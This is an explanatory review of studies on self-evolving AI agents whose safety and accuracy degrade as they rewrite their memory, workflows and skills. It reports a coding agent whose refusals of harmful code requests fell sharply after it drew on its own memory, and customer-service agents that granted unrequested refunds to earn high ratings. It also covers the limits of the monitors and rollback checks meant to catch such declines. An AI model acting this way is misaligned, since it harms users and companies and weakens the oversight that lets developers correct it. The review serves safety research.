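In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that updated their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps and model calls they use on a task).

In the main memory test, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 software problems for three rounds and drew strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies in its prompt and 54.4% with them. The share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining 25% of its answers with the strategies were neither refusals nor successes.

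In the workflow test, an automatic search for a better way to solve programming problems began with one model call per problem and ended with a workflow that made three attempts and picked one. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selecting step could choose a more detailed answer over a safer one. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of the time, all three would refuse only 4.8% of the time. A selector that chose a refusal only when all three attempts refused could therefore explain nearly the whole drop without the underlying model becoming any less cautious, although attempts at the same request are probably not independent.

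Another memory test used 40 short histories of past actions and their ratings, drawn from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Many models repeated highly rated actions even when doing so harmed the user or the company, for example by offering a refund that nobody had requested. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the test does not show how often agents acquire such bad precedents on their own.

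| Test | Measure | Before | After | After, with a corrective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Agents with past ratings | Unsafe choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

Some corrective prompts instructed agents to treat their memories as reference material and decide independently, while others instructed the selection step to pay attention to safety. Extra safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75% in a model that had retrained itself on coding tasks it had created. Neither the prompts nor the extra training restored safety to its original level.

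The tool tests are less relevant here because they do not show that the agents had lost anything. Agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, but there was no earlier, safer version to compare them with.

The loss can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

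### Why success makes an agent less cautious

In the coding test, the agent with memory also had a longer prompt, and length alone might have affected its refusals. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* by having agents collect notes only from harmless tasks, on websites and in a simulated household. All seven models they tested carried out more harmful requests with these notes than without them. On one set of browser tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests without notes, 51% with notes, and 38% when equally long additional instructions replaced the notes. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 17%, 22% and 17%. The increase therefore came mainly from the content of the notes.

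The notes described how to complete tasks, and the more of them an agent retrieved, the less safely it behaved. But some of the measured decline came from greater competence rather than less caution. Zhao and colleagues inspected cases where the notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, arose mainly because the notes had corrected the format of the agent's output. Without the notes, formatting errors had kept the agent from completing the harmful task.

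The agents did not recover on their own, even in runs of up to 800 steps, which is unsurprising because harmless tasks never produce lessons about refusing. When the researchers also stored refusals of harmful requests, the agents stayed safer but began to refuse harmless ones too.

### Notes that get worse with rewriting

Agents can also lose useful knowledge about the tasks they are rewarded for. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes "context collapse" in an agent that rewrote all its notes after every task in AppWorld, a benchmark that uses simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps, the agent's notes were 18,282 tokens long and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, it condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without notes.

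This was a single case, but the proposed remedy addresses its cause by preventing the model from rewriting all its notes at once. The agent keeps its notes as separate numbered items, each with a count of how often it helped or harmed. The model proposes small additions, and ordinary software merges them into the list.

Performance can also decline gradually. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 always solved without notes. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it go through the set repeatedly, updating its notes after each puzzle. By the tenth round, its accuracy on the same puzzles had fallen to 52.6%. When it wrote its notes in one pass over the whole set, accuracy stayed at 100%. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated updating must have caused the decline.

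To find out which part of the updating was responsible, they varied what the model could see and change. The table gives its accuracy after 400 steps on a larger stream of puzzles.

| How the agent updates its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
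| Keeps the original records and writes no summaries | 76.6% |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. But preventing it added only about 7 points, and hiding the old notes as well added another 20, so earlier mistakes seem to have done at least as much harm by influencing later notes. Even the best note-writing method did worse than the original records, so the model also lost some detail the first time it summarized a puzzle. But keeping every record isn't a permanent solution, because the collection grows without limit.

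More capable models declined later or less, but they still declined. When a coding agent had full control over its own notes, GPT-5.5 peaked at 80% and ended at 68%, compared with 78% without notes. DeepSeek V4 Pro peaked at 40% and ended at 18%, compared with 28% without notes. Claude Sonnet 5 peaked at 58% and ended at 48%, which was still above the 40% it scored without notes. Measuring from the highest score exaggerates the declines somewhat, because a peak is partly luck.

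These errors accumulate much as mutations do in a gene that is not under selection, because nothing tests a new version of the notes before it replaces the old one. The coding agent's loss of refusals has a different cause. Keeping the original records would not have prevented it, because those records also contained only harmless tasks, so the agent needed examples or tests of refusal. Accumulated errors visibly worsen an agent's usual work, but an agent that is losing an unrewarded skill may be improving at that work.

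### Notes that fit too narrowly

Notes can also become too specific to be useful elsewhere. Zhang, Lin and colleagues repeatedly gave an agent puzzles from a single family. Its notes still worked on the exact puzzles it had seen, but its performance collapsed on simple variations. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill that had grown to 50 rules, some tied to particular cells in particular files. Each rule fixed a real failure, but together they made the skill harder to use.

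How well agents avoid this depends on the model. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex built a small library of skills and reused them often, while GPT-4o accumulated a larger library and seldom used it.

When an agent changes tasks, it can lose skills it learned for earlier ones. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, had an agent study algebra, geometry and number theory in turn, with a library that held only 30 skills. Once the library was full, the agent deleted the skills it used least, so geometry skills began to disappear when it moved on to number theory. Merging similar skills and protecting those that had often been useful raised final algebra scores from 84.3% to 85.9% with GPT-5 nano, and from 82.6% to 84.4% with GPT-4o mini.

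In a separate test with fixed weights, Yu and colleagues measured accuracy on three earlier mathematics topics before and after an agent added notes on geometry. Accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.6%, or to 83.3% when the agent protected its most reliable notes. These differences are small, and the test used a single random seed, so they could be partly due to chance.

### Restoring an earlier version

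Whether such a loss is a trap depends on whether the agent or a developer has to fix it. Zhao's agents did not recover the missing behavior by themselves, because their work never rewarded it. But if only the notes have changed, a developer can restore the earlier agent without retraining by loading an earlier copy of them.

Deleting only the faulty notes works much less well. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) let an agent working on command-line tasks add every skill it wrote to its library. Its performance peaked in the third of five rounds and ended only 2 points above the first. Deleting the skills that had caused the decline recovered just 17% of the loss, because the model had seen those skills when writing later ones and had repeated their errors. *SkillFlow* (2026) also found that later tasks inherited errors from a bad skill, and that models differed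 mainly in how well they repaired such skills.

A developer can reverse this damage, which Shang and colleagues call irreversible, if they have a complete copy of the library from before the errors. Restoring the whole library from round three would bring back its performance but lose any good skills written since. *ChronoMem* (2026) provides snapshots of an agent's entire memory, whereas a feature in Google's Vertex AI restores one entry at a time.

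Someone still has to notice the loss. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tests, on a simulated robot, a rule that automatically restores the previous version when performance falls more than 15% below the median of the last three iterations. This could catch a sudden collapse, but not a slow decline. If performance fell by 5% per iteration, it would never be more than about 10% below that median, so it could halve in 14 iterations without triggering the rule.

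Even a more sensitive monitor of task performance could have failed to detect the change in Shao's coding agent, because refusing harmful requests was not part of its work. The developer therefore has to keep testing skills that the agent's current work does not use. Shao and colleagues recommend running safety tests before each update takes effect and labeling the versions that pass, so that people know which to restore, but they did not test this procedure.

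Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a similar check in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*. They let agents propose new rules for themselves, then replayed past tasks to see whether each rule helped. Of the 383 rules the check rejected, 211 (55%) had fixed the problem they were written for but damaged something that had worked before. Some of these may be false alarms, because an agent's scores vary from run to run and a small drop on any one measure was enough for rejection. Each check also replayed at most two earlier successes, and it could not detect damage to behavior that no saved case covered.

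Checking skills before they enter the library may work better than restoring old versions. When Shang and colleagues admitted only skills that passed these checks, the agent improved in every round and finished at 72%. Without checks, its best round was 10 points lower, so restoring that version would still have left a worse agent. The final test set had only 25 tasks, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

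An old copy of the notes may also be incompatible with the agent's current tools. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends saving the configuration and tool versions as well, and testing the recovery procedure in advance. It also points out that some of an agent's actions in outside systems cannot be reversed. Restoring the customer-service agent's memory from round 50 would remove its rule about refunds but would not recover the money already paid out.
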